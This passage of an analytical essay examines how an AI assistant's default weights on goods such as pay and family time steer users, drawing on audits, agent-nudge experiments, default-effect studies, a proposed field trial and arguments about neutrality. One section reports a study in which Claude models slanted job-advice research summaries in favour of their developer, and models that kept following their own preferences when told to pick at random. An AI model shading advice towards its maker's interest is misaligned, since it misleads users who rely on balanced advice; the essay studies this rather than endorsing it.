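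These results are weaker evidence of a fixed weighting than they look. Tesla can appear in nearly every list of five electric cars while the order and the other four names change with the user's priorities. The models also had only the wording of the question to indicate the type of user. Still, a budget-conscious buyer and a buyer who wants the newest technology should not usually get the same shortlist, and a favourite that appears for both suggests that the models give fame a lot of weight. The assistants used by Zac and Gal's shoppers also favoured established brands.

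Together, the two audits suggest that models differ in how they weigh price against other considerations but often favor the same famous names. Both audits tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer versions have since replaced those models in the main products, so the leanings found may be out of date.

### How many users change a setting

A user can override a leaning by saying in the conversation what matters to her. Arunasalam and colleagues expect people to do this inconsistently, but they did not measure it. They observed that the models rarely asked users about their preferences. Only GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally did, asking about the size of the tip or the user's interest in particular shares.

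OpenAI's Model Spec allows this because it lets an assistant act on its best guess when the user hasn't stated a preference.

ChatGPT also has settings that last across conversations. One is custom instructions, a text field where, according to OpenAI, people on the free plan can write up to 1,500 characters about how they want the assistant to respond. A user could write that family time matters more to her than pay. Other settings control style, such as a "Friendly" tone or the amount of warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people use any of these settings.

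It has published figures on the choice of model. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to switch by hand to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was designed to choose between fast and slow answers automatically, as 9to5Mac (2025) explains. A few days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the share of users who used a reasoning model each day. Dataconomy (2025) quotes the post:

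- Free users went from less than 1 percent to 7 percent.
- Subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, went from 7 to 24 percent.

On an ordinary day before the change, more than 99 percent of free users and 93 percent of Plus users used only the fast models. Willison (2025), a software developer, took the figures to show how few people had used the old menu to upgrade. Fast Company (2025) concluded that many people were not using AI to its full extent.

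The episode has weaknesses as a natural experiment. The figures are OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The heavy publicity for GPT-5, OpenAI's removal of many older models, and the higher reasoning limits Altman announced in the same days could each have raised the numbers. But the automatic switch was not working for much of launch day, which would have lowered them.

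Daily shares also understate how many people ever change a setting. If every Plus user had picked a reasoning model once a fortnight, spread evenly across days, the daily share would have been about 7 percent, the same as the figure Altman gave. The daily figures therefore don't establish whether most users had never opened the menu.

In December 2025 OpenAI reversed the change for people on the free plan and on Go, the $5 plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note and attributes the reversal to cost in its title, while The Decoder suggests that most users did not want to wait for slow answers. Counting how many of these users then asked for reasoning themselves would show how much of the August rise came from the automatic switch. Whatever the main reason, OpenAI changed how it handled free users' questions twice in about four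 months, without those users touching a setting.

A second figure concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it launched GPT-5 and then restored after some paying users complained. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and gave this as a reason for retiring it. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a low number, and the percentage depends on which users are counted. If only paying users could select GPT-4o, and one user in twenty paid, then the figure would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. That is still few, although the complaints show that some people care a great deal about which model they get.

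Many users can't choose which model they use. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, only paid plans included the menu of models. When that model became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A later OpenAI help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free and Go users, who have no access to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. If two models weigh pay and family time differently, these users get the weights of whichever model OpenAI assigns.

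The share of people who switch models is probably a poor estimate of the share who would correct an assistant's weights. Switching models means opening a menu and knowing what the names mean, while correcting a weight can take one sentence, such as "I'd rather be home by six." But a user has a reason to write that sentence only if she notices that the advice rests on a priority different from her own, and that priority, unlike the model menu, may not be visible.

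### Agents and the defaults of other websites

When an agent acts for the user, the websites it visits have defaults too. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) tested how strongly language models respond to such defaults, using a game from earlier studies of people. Each basket in the game holds several kinds of prize, and each kind is worth a known number of points. A basket's value is a weighted sum, like the score of a job, but the game states the weights, so there is a right answer. The contents are hidden in cells, and the player loses points for each cell uncovered.

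In some rounds, the game offered a default basket, which the player could accept or decline. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) explain in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the paper, that this was the basket with the most prizes when every prize counts the same. It was therefore the best choice for a player who weighted all prizes equally. Other rounds suggested a basket or made one kind of prize cheaper to inspect. The table compares people with the models, mostly using the published results as reported by Dolan (2026) in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

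| What the game did | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a default basket | 88% chose it | Several chose it 99% to 100% of the time |
| Suggested a random basket at the start | 35% took it | 62% to 99% in the earlier version |
| Suggested a basket after the player had chosen | 25% took it | Some only 7% to 13% |
| Made a less valuable prize cheaper to inspect | 57% followed the cue | Most 83% to 100% |

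The published study covers 14 models, and the earlier version covers 8. Without a default, people in the earlier version chose the same basket 51 percent of the time, and most models were close to that. The default moved people by 37 percentage points and the most compliant models by about 49. Strong compliance was common among the eight models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up near the human figure.

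Accepting the default often helped. People earned an average of 161 points without it and 175 with it, while the models earned 176 to 180 with it. The best possible play earned about 184. Equal weights were a decent guide in this game, and accepting them saved the effort of looking. But the models followed bad cues as well as good ones, and similar scores could come from very different ways of choosing.

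The cheaper prize may be the closest parallel to value weights. Job sites usually show the salary in the listing but mention evening work only in the full description, if at all. An agent that starts with whatever is easiest to read could give pay more influence than its weights imply.

Models that reasoned for longer sometimes behaved more like humans, but inconsistently. Dolan reports the researchers' estimate that running such agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much. A grid of hidden prizes is also very unlike a real website, though the same team concluded from shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) that superficial cues easily change agents' choices.

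*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated online supermarket. The researchers asked 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to buy groceries for a meal with friends. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. In one condition the shop preselected one of the two, and the researchers varied which one.

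Agents with reasoning switched off kept the preselected product 92 percent of the time, and agents with high reasoning kept it 86 percent of the time. With reasoning off, a product was therefore chosen 92 percent of the time when it was the default and 8 percent when the other product was, a gap of 84 percentage points. With high reasoning, the gap was 72 points. The average gap for people making yes-or-no choices was 27 points, though those studies covered very different decisions.

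Reasoning helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it, which is no more often than chance would predict. But reasoning did not reduce the influence of every cue. When the shop displayed one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it.

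The agents were asked only to select their preferred products, with no instructions about price, taste or the environment. An agent with no grounds for preferring the other carton of milk can reasonably keep the preselected one. An agent with a clear instruction might ignore the default, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment does match the case of a user who has stated no weights, and the agents in it almost always kept the shop's choice.

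Site defaults can reinforce or counteract an agent's own leaning. Suppose the user in the two-job example sends an agent to a job site. With equal weights the agent prefers job A, and a site that preselects A reinforces that preference. A site that preselects job B might get her the better job by accident. Stating her weights would correct the agent's leaning but not necessarily the site's. If the site's default minimum-salary filter removes job B, an agent that leaves the filter on will recommend A even after she tells it to give pay a weight of 0.35, because it never compares the two jobs.

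Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites label preselected options in a form that software can read, so that agents can discount them. They also suggest that agents check important actions against the user's stated criteria before carrying them out, but this check can't help users who haven't stated any criteria.

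## What the default studies predict about an assistant's weights

Default weights change a decision only if the user goes along with them and they favour a different option from the one that other weights would favour. Write s for the share of users who keep the default weights and choose accordingly, and c for the share of decisions in which two candidate weightings pick different options. Replacing one weighting with the other then moves choices by about

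s × c

### The formula applied to the two jobs

Suppose users' own weights on pay are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and s is 60 percent. Job A is better for anyone whose weight is above 3/7, so 57 percent of the users who decide for themselves take it. Those who decide for themselves are 40 percent of all users, so the ones among them who take Job A are about 23 percent of all users.

| Default weight on pay | Recommended job | Take A by following the default | Take A by their own weights | Total taking A |
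|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| 0.45 | A | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| 0.40 | B | 0% | 23% | 23% |

Moving the default from 0.5 to 0.45 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.45 to 0.4 shifts 60 percent of users from one job to the other. So for a single pair of jobs, c is either 0 or 1.

Over many decisions, c depends on where the thresholds fall. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, c equals the distance between the two weights. Defaults of 0.5 and 0.35 would then lead to different choices in 15 percent of decisions, and a c of 30 percent would require weights as far apart as 0.5 and 0.2. c is lower when some decisions include an option that is better on everything, because that option is best at every weight. Longer lists of options tend to raise c. With ten jobs, the best one can change up to nine times as the weight on pay rises from 0 to 1.

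### When people's own weights affect whether they keep the default

The totals of 83 and 23 percent depend on the assumption that whether a user keeps the default is unrelated to the user's own weights. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call this consistency independence and expect it to fail often. Attentive people may differ from others in education or experience, which can also affect what they want. People may also make the effort to leave a default only when they have a lot to lose by keeping it.

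Goldin and Reck tested the assumption on records from the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. Participation in the pension was 49.1 percent under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out. If nobody reacted against the default, it therefore determined whether about 37 percent of employees joined. Of the other 63 percent, 78 percent preferred to join. But groups of employees who were less sensitive to the default also tended to have a stronger preference for joining. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 71 percent of the default-followers preferred to join. In a model where people follow the default because they have little at stake, the figure is 56 percent.

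If the same users keep the default under both weightings, a correlation between keeping it and users' own weights changes the share who take job A under each weighting, but not the gap between the two shares. For example, if everyone who decides for themselves prefers job A, the shares are 100 and 40 percent, still 60 points apart.

The formula fails when different people keep different defaults. Suppose users keep a default only if it is within 0.3 of their own weight. With defaults of 0.5 and 0.4, 60 percent keep it in each case, so the formula predicts a gap of 60 points in the share taking job A. The actual shares are 80 and 30 percent, a gap of 50 points. With defaults of 0.8 and 0.2, half of users keep the default in each case, so the formula predicts a gap of 50 points. The actual gap is 7, because nearly everyone who keeps either default would have chosen the same job anyway. Pension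 savers switched away from a default contribution rate of 12 percent more often than from lower ones, so the formula is safer for comparing moderate weightings than extreme ones.

A user who can't see the weight can't judge how far it is from her own, but she can still reject a recommendation that looks bad. If each user rejects any job that is more than 1.5 points worse by her own weights, the gap between defaults of 0.5 and 0.4 is 43 points. In that case, the users who are easiest to steer also lose the least.

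### A range for s

The average gap of 27 points in the default studies gives an s of 27 percent if nobody reacts against a default. With a c of 30 percent, the predicted shift is about 8 points. Correcting the estimates for publication bias can reduce the predicted shift to about 2 points.

The figure is much higher for MovieLens, a film recommendation site. From November 2014 to March 2015, it assigned each returning user one of three ranking algorithms at random and told them that they could change it. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, followed 3,005 of these users. Only 24.9 percent ever tried another algorithm. Among those who did, the starting algorithm had no detectable effect on which one they ended up with, so the initial assignment mattered for the other 75 percent. The algorithm affected which films users saw, since the three algorithms'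 lists of 24 films contained an average of 54 different films between them, out of a possible 72.

The table converts these figures into predicted shifts. The first two rows convert Cohen's d into percentage points for shares centred on 50 percent.

| Basis for s | s | Shift if c = 30% | Shift if c = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure nudges after bias correction (d = 0.12) | 6% | 2 points | 1 point |
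| The same, if their average effect is not zero (d about 0.25) | 12% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Average gap in the default studies | 27% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Pension enrolment at one American company | 37% | 11 points | 6 points |
| Users who never changed their MovieLens algorithm | 75% | 23 points | 11 points |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not forecasts, because no study has measured s or c for an assistant's weights. The MovieLens figure is almost certainly too high, because it counts people who kept a ranking rule but could still watch any film they liked. Some may have looked at the alternatives and been content with the rule they had.

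For an assistant, s is the share of users who keep the weights multiplied by the share of those users whose choice the recommendation changes. Assistants instructed to promote a novel produced a gap of 36 points, and multiplying that by the 75 percent who keep the weights gives 27, which matches the average default study only by coincidence. The true product is probably lower, since ordinary advice is less insistent than a sales pitch. A shift of 2 to 8 points therefore seems a reasonable guess for two weightings that lead to different recommendations in 30 percent of decisions, and about half as much for weights of 0.5 and 0.35. The difference between an assistant's users and people who get no recommendation would be smaller still.

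An average of 8 points could be distributed across users in two ways. If some people habitually follow defaults, 27 users in 100 would have about three in ten of their decisions changed, and the other 73 would have none changed. If whether people follow a default depends on the decision, the changes would be spread over more people and concentrated in choices they care little about. Habitual following is more worrying for the individual, because the same weights could lead one person to the wrong job, home and treatment.

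### Conditions that would strengthen or weaken the effect

The table lists features of assistants that could make s differ from the average in the default studies. "Tested" means researchers varied the feature itself in an experiment, though never with an assistant's default weights. "Inferred" means related evidence suggests the effect.

| Condition | Expected influence | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
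| Users do not see the weights | Larger | Inferred | Automatic enrolment had a larger effect on German workers who did not know whether they were enrolled |
| Advice reads as endorsement | Larger | Tested | Doubts about a keyboard seller removed the default effect |
| Users have not formed preferences | Larger | Inferred | Default effects are larger for consumer choices, where people may hold preferences less firmly |
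| The assistant offers no opt-out | Larger | Tested | Having to solve puzzles to change a preselected donation raised acceptance from 34 to 59 percent |
| An agent acts for the user | Larger | Unknown | Agents usually keep a shop's defaults, but the tests had no users who could step in |
| Users state preferences in conversation | Smaller | Unknown | Nobody has published how often they do |
| Users can argue back | Smaller | Inferred | People warned of partisan bias argued more and changed their minds less |
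| Users care strongly | Smaller | Inferred | Many Firefox users left Yahoo for a search engine they preferred |
| Users take time | Smaller | Tested | Without a 2-second limit, the gap in donations fell from 45 to 10 points |
| Users act later | Smaller | Inferred | Many people agreed to visit the organ donor register, but few registered |

A user who can see a tool's sliders may still not know the exact weights behind its ranking. *Understanding the Role of User Interface for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Hong, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design in which people rate each criterion separately and the tool divides each rating by the total. Suppose a job tool has seven criteria, all preset to 3 out of 5, and a user raises family time to 5. Family time then gets 5/23, or 22 percent, of the weight. The six criteria she never touched get the other 78 percent, so she still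 relies mostly on defaults after correcting one weight.

In a conversation, the weights can change without the user knowing. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote a message from a user with an interesting job who had been offered another with slightly higher pay and a small team to lead. The user asked only for research on whether interesting work matters as much as friends claimed. The researchers varied the names of the two employers. Research summaries from Anthropic's Claude models favoured leaving more when Anthropic had made the offer than when the user already worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

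One paper cited in the answers argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more interesting one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The implied weight on interesting work therefore depended on a company's name. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55 percent of answers when Anthropic made the offer, but in 6 percent when Anthropic was the current employer. Someone reading one answer could not see which papers the model would have cited if the employer's name had been different. The experiment did not test whether the answers affected anyone's decision.

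Defaults may have a strong effect even on people who don't see them as recommendations. In *Default pull* (2012), participants divided money using a computer interface that left the top option selected, apparently by accident. Varying the default changed the average amount given by 17 percent of the total. The design ruled out inattention, the effort of changing the selection and information conveyed by the default as explanations. An assistant's weights might therefore influence users who don't regard them as advice, although participants could see the default and users may not be able to see the weights.

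Stating preferences should weaken default weights, but only if the user knows what she wants and the assistant follows what she says. GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* reports that when MovieLens users could adjust how popular their recommended films were, some kept the existing setting, others changed their top recommendations completely, and most wanted more popular films. Users also said the adjusted lists fitted their preferences better. People can evidently have views about a weight that they never express until someone gives them a control.

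Language models don't always follow instructions to ignore their preferences. Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two weekend activities, ignoring any preferences. GPT-5.5's picks still had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings it had given the activities in other conversations. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flip tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what the models thought would be good for the user. By analogy, a user who gives pay a weight of 0.35 might get better results if a simple program calculated the weighted scores than if the model tried to apply the weight itself.

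An assistant could also infer weights from earlier conversations, so that users would not have to state them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people value in AI responses, suggests that this would be unreliable for people with short histories. People's stated priorities carried useful information, but estimates of individual weights from short histories were poorly reproducible, and personal information improved predictions only slightly on average.

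### Many small shifts in the same direction

An 8-point shift would be hard for any one user to notice, but if a million people used the same assistant to choose between jobs, switching its weights could change 80,000 choices in the same direction. The total effect depends on whether other sources of advice favor the same choices.

Suppose each careers site raises or lowers the share of its users who take the better-paid job by 4 points, and each site's direction is as random as a coin toss. If one site serves everybody, the overall share moves by 4 points. With 100 equally popular sites, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical movement is 4/√100, or 0.4 points. If the sites' leanings are correlated at 0.5, it is

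4 × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 2.8 points

The audits of deployed assistants found both differences and shared favourites, so some correlation is likely. Pension defaults, by contrast, vary between employers.

When different sites make opposite mistakes that cancel out, this protects the overall distribution of jobs, but it does not help someone who values family time and uses a site that favours pay. A large shift in applications may also produce a smaller shift in employment. If an assistant sends thousands more people after the same well-paid vacancies, most of them will not get the job.

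### An experiment to test the prediction

A public employment service could run the missing trial. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two field experiments with job seekers in the French region of Auvergne–Rhône–Alpes. The researchers invited 102,314 people and enrolled 18,947 in 2022, then invited 150,000 and enrolled 30,973 in 2023. They randomly assigned participants to groups and emailed them recommended vacancies, chosen by different rules for different groups. There was no control group. In 2023, one group received recommendations from the employment service's own scoring system, whose strict exclusions left 15.4 percent of job seekers with no recommended offers.

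A test of default weights could use the same kind of recruitment. Some weeks beforehand, each participant would state her own weights using swing weighting, as in the British government guide. The researchers would then assign her at random to one of four groups:

1. An assistant that gives pay a weight of 0.5 and does not mention it.
2. The same assistant with a weight of 0.35.
3. An active-choice control, in which the assistant shows how the ranking changes with the weights and asks her to set them before it recommends anything.
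4. The same job descriptions in random order, with no recommendation.

The main outcome would be which of the shortlisted jobs she applies for. Employment records six months later would show whether she took it. The analysis should include people in the active-choice group who never answer, since leaving them out would make that group look more decided than it is.

The researchers could find c without an experiment by running both weightings on every participant's shortlist and counting how often the top job differs. They could then use the trial to estimate s from the participants whose top job differs. The formula also predicts that groups 1 and 2 will make the same choices when both weightings favour the same job. If their choices differed in those cases, the assistant would be influencing people through something other than its recommendation, such as the order in which it discusses pay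 and family time.

Randomising how easy it is to change the weights would show what people who follow the default want. Goldin and Reck illustrate the method with a company that asks customers to share data. Suppose 40 percent agree under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out, but with a simpler form the figures are 45 and 50 percent. The share who follow the default falls from 25 to 5 percent, so the simpler form lets another 20 percent choose for themselves. Agreement under opt-in rises by only 5 points, so a quarter of that 20 percent wanted to share their data.

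A later version could replace the assistant with an agent that applies for jobs itself, using a design based on *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026). In that study, participants choose between lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent and decide which kind of information it will receive before it chooses lotteries for them. A job trial could compare agents that are given a person's stated weights, her past choices or neither.

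The comparison with active choice determines the sample size. If the active-choice group falls halfway between the two default groups, it differs from each by half of s. The table assumes that c is 30 percent, that about half of people choose each job, and that the trial should have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

| s | Gap between one default and active choice | Participants per group |
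|---|---|---|
| 27% | 13.5 points | 720 |
| 12.5% | 6.25 points | 3,350 |
| 6% | 3 points | 14,500 |

A trial planned around the middle row would need 13,400 people across the four groups. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, about 30 percent of the people who had to consult an assistant dropped out. At that rate, the planned trial would need to enrol about 19,000 people, roughly the number of job seekers who signed up for the French experiment in 2022.

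## Whether any default weighting can be neutral

Even a shift of a few percentage points would push many people towards the same kind of job, so a company might look for default weights that don't push them in any direction. Whether such weights exist depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have long debated the similar question of whether a state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

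### Three meanings of neutral

A policy is neutral in aim if its makers did not intend to favour anybody's way of life. The American philosopher John Rawls described this sense of neutrality as the state doing nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", which is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*). A policy is neutral in justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one way of life is better than another. It is neutral in effect if people choose as they would have chosen without it.

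Equal weights on pay and family time can meet some of these standards and fail others. They are neutral in aim if they emerged from training and nobody at the company thought about them. They are also neutral in justification if the company keeps them because it knows nothing about the user, but not if it keeps them because it thinks a career gives life meaning. Either way, they are not neutral in effect if more users take job A than would have without the assistant.

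Neutrality in aim is the easiest kind to claim and the least useful to someone choosing a job, because an assistant can strongly favour higher-paid jobs without anybody having intended it. It is also hard to verify. Fisher and colleagues point out that outsiders can't fully know a decision-maker's intentions and that the consequences of a decision are uncertain. Testing for neutrality in effect requires a comparison group that gets no recommendation, which most default studies lack. Even then, people in that group may be using a website that sorts jobs by salary, so the test can only compare one influence with another.

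Unlike a state, a company can't compel anybody to use its assistant. In the United States it also has free-speech rights, which Fisher and colleagues list among the reasons against neutrality. But they argue that the principles of neutrality still apply to AI developers. The case is strongest where users can't choose between models or see how a model weighs one good against another, because being able to leave then gives them little protection.

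### The argument that some starting point is unavoidable

The best-known argument against looking for neutral defaults is in Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food in the way she thinks best for them, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own.

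Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend that a cafeteria director arrange the food at random or in a way that makes customers obese. Arranging it to match what customers would choose on their own sounds neutral, but if the order of the food determines what people pick, there may be no independent choice for her to copy. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she can't avoid influencing her customers and should do it in the way that helps them most, while leaving every dish available.

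The first part of the argument applies directly to an assistant that recommends jobs. The assistant has to give pay some weight, and any weight favours some jobs over others. The conclusion needs a further premise, because an influence can be unavoidable without being deliberate.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch pressed this objection in a 2010 article that Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They accept that shaping choices is permissible when it is unavoidable, but hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have chosen just as badly without it. For example, they think a subliminal television message that made people brush their teeth would threaten people's control over their own decisions more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine at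 least knows why she is doing it.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply that the distinction between deliberate and accidental influence matters much less once the person in charge can predict the effects. They imagine a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, who knows roughly what customers will choose under every arrangement, including the current one. Even if she leaves it alone, she has chosen its effects. If the cafeteria fires her, the remaining staff reproduce her arrangement by accident, and an equally expert successor leaves it in place, customers have as much reason to complain about him as about her. They have a stronger complaint against "Naïve Bill", who understands only one technique and tries it on them, because he could have refrained from using it.

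Carolyn needs only a fairly good idea of which food each arrangement promotes among her customers as a group, and she needn't predict what any one of them will eat. A company can meet this standard for the direction of its assistant's influence by calculating which job wins at each weight, even though the size of the influence remains uncertain. After that, it can't defend a lean towards pay by saying it came from the training data. A weakness of this view is that it gives companies a reason not to find out which way their assistants lean. Ivanković and Moles answer that such ignorance gets harder to maintain as knowledge of behaviour spreads, and that competent managers are better than incompetent ones. They also stress that their argument doesn't settle which direction an influence should take, so it leaves open which weights an assistant should have.

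### Equal weights and random weights

Equal weights are not neutral, even though they treat every good alike, because the result depends on how somebody has divided up the goods. If job A scores 9 on pay and 5 on family time, and job B scores 5 and 8, then equal weights favor job A by 7 to 6.5. If family time is then split into evenings and weekends, and each job keeps its family-time score on both, equal weights on the three goods give job A (9 + 5 + 5)/3, or 6.33, and job B (5 + 8 + 8)/3, or 7. The recommendation switches to job B, although nothing about the jobs or the user has changed.

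If the list contains m kinds of pay and n kinds of family time, equal weights give pay a total weight of m/(m + n). Job A ranks first when this weight exceeds 3/7, that is, when 4m > 3n.

Random weights have the same problem. Suppose the assistant draws its weights so that every combination adding up to 1 is equally likely. The table shows how the way goods are listed affects both methods, again assuming that each job scores the same on every kind of pay and the same on every kind of family time.

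| Goods on the list | Total weight on pay if all are equal | Job that equal weights recommend | Chance that random weights recommend A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, family time | 0.50 | A | 57% |
| Pay, evenings, weekends | 0.33 | B | 33% |
| Salary, bonus, family time | 0.67 | A | 82% |
| Salary, bonus, evenings, weekends, holidays | 0.40 | B | 43% |

The swing weighting that the British government guide recommends would avoid this problem. People who compare the gain in evenings with the gain in pay should give evenings less weight than they would give family time as a whole. But swing weighting relies on somebody's judgments about the goods, which equal weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

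The result of equal weighting also depends on how each good is scaled, and sometimes on jobs nobody would choose. If the assistant scores each good from the worst offer on the user's list to the best, A and B tie at 5 points each. Adding a job rated 1 on pay and 6 on family time, which is worse than B on both, lowers the bottom of the pay scale to 1. B's pay score then rises from 0 to 5, and B beats A by 7.5 to 5. If the added job is instead rated 5 on pay and 0 on family time, A wins by about 8.1 to 5. Fixed scales prevent these reversals, but someone has to choose where each scale starts and ends.

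One advantage of randomness is that no designer chooses the recommendation for a particular user. Ivanković and Moles examine this defence and mostly reject it. They doubt that a doctor could randomise how she presents a diagnosis. In a cafeteria, a truly random layout might promote food that is dangerous to people with a rare illness. A manager who rules out harmful layouts has already started designing, and could just as well rule out useless ones.

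In the jobs example, random weights on the two-good list would give the user whose own weight on pay is 0.35 the right recommendation 43 percent of the time, while a fixed weight of 0.5 would always give her the wrong one. If she asked twice and got different answers, she might also notice that the advice varies. But two people in the same situation could get different advice for no reason connected to either of them, and few people would want a doctor or careers adviser to work this way.

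### Population averages and the people who follow the default

Instead of treating all goods alike, a company could survey people and use the average weights, but people's answers about a tradeoff can depend on the default in the question. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which law students were asked about two extra weeks of holiday. The median student would give up $6,000 in salary to get the weeks when they were not part of the job, but wanted $13,000 to give them up when state law included them unless the employee waived them. An average based on the second version would make free time worth more than twice as much as an average based on the first.

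Choices in real markets raise the same problem. In New Jersey, the default car insurance was once a cheaper policy without a full right to sue, and about 20 percent of drivers paid extra for that right. In Pennsylvania, the default was a more expensive policy that included the full right, and 75 percent of drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that the two states' drivers wanted different things. Yet the choices in New Jersey alone would suggest that most drivers don't want the right to sue, and those in Pennsylvania alone would suggest the opposite.

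Goldin and Reck offer a way to get some information out of such data. Their method starts from people who would make the same choice under either default, because for these people the default can't explain the choice. Let y₁ be the share who choose an option when it is the default and y₀ the share who choose it when it is not. If nobody reacts against the default, the people who choose the option either way make up y₀ of the population, and those who reject it either way make up 1 − y₁. Among people who choose consistently, the share who prefer the option is

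y₀ / (y₀ + 1 − y₁)

For the insurance figures, this gives 0.20/(0.20 + 0.25), so 44 percent of the drivers who would choose the same policy under either default favour the right to sue. The other 55 percent of drivers bought whichever policy was the default, so the share of all drivers who want the right to sue could be anywhere between 20 and 75 percent. The calculation also assumes that the two states' drivers are interchangeable, an assumption that a randomised experiment would not need.

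Narrowing the range requires knowing how people's preferences relate to whether they follow defaults, which the pension records left uncertain. This matters because a default changes the choices only of the people who follow it. Goldin (2015) argues in *Which Way To Nudge?* that policymakers should ask what those people prefer rather than what the majority prefers.

Suppose 100 users are choosing between jobs A and B. Sixty decide for themselves, and 45 of them prefer B. The other 40 follow the assistant, and 30 of them would be better off with A. An assistant that recommends B because a majority of 55 prefers it sends 30 people to the wrong job, while recommending A would send only 10. Averages also hide disagreement. If half of the users give pay a weight of 0.2 and half give it 0.6, an assistant that uses the average of 0.4 recommends B to everybody.

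Even a perfect version of the Goldin and Reck method would have limits for an assistant. Someone who takes job A under both weightings may still be responding to something both answers share, such as opening with the salary. Her choice also shows only that her weight on pay is above 3/7, so it helps little with a different pair of jobs.

In *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck consider people who don't know in advance how much they would gain from choosing actively. A user who wrongly assumes that two jobs are similar might follow the assistant, and her lack of interest would be weak evidence of how much she stood to lose.

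### Weights inferred from the user

An assistant could avoid averages by inferring each user's own weights from her earlier conversations. Fisher and colleagues call the political version of this "reflective neutrality", because the system mirrors the user's views. They contrast it with uniform neutrality, under which every user gets the same treatment. An assistant can't fully achieve both, because giving each user's values equal respect means using her own weight on pay rather than a weight of 0.5 for everyone.

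Inferred weights still favour whatever the user has done or said before, and the assistant may have influenced some of that. Suppose a user works extra evening shifts for a year because the assistant recommended them. The assistant then infers from her history that she cares a lot about pay, so it raises its weight on pay and recommends more shifts. This is the insurance problem again, with one person's record instead of a state's.

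*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay on political advice, warns against inferring what users want without telling them. It cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model unusually agreeable, which the company soon reversed. People asking a political question may be undecided, angry or testing the model, so a guess about what they want to hear tends towards agreement. The essay also reports research its author did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which Democrats liked left-leaning answers better than right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. If the same is true of personal advice, users who approve of a flattering recommendation might still prefer a more balanced one.

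People may not have a "true" weight to find. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* criticises the idea of judging people's mistakes against their own true preferences. If the weight someone gives to pay changes with how the question is asked, an assistant that calls one answer the real one is choosing for her.

### Unranked lists and active choice

Assistants could also stop short of a recommendation, for example by removing only the dominated options, those that another option matches or beats on every good and beats on at least one. The third job from earlier scores 6 on pay and 8 on family time. Job B drops out because it pays less than that job and offers no more family time. The assistant would then list job A and the third job without ranking them. No weight on pay between 0 and 1 would justify choosing B over the third job, so the assistant can give this advice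 to anybody.

But the list still depends on how the assistant divides up the goods. If it splits family time into evenings and weekends, B might score 9 and 7 while the third job scores 7 and 9. Both would still average 8 on family time, but B would no longer be dominated. The list also depends on which goods the assistant includes. If it omits commuting, it could leave B off the list even if B is the only job within walking distance of the user's house.

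Such lists also become less useful as the number of goods grows. If ten jobs have random, unrelated scores on each good, on average about 3 are undominated with two goods, 5 with three and 7 with four. Real lists would often be longer, since jobs that pay well tend to take more time. A list also has to put some job at the top, and people click on the top item far more often than on the rest.

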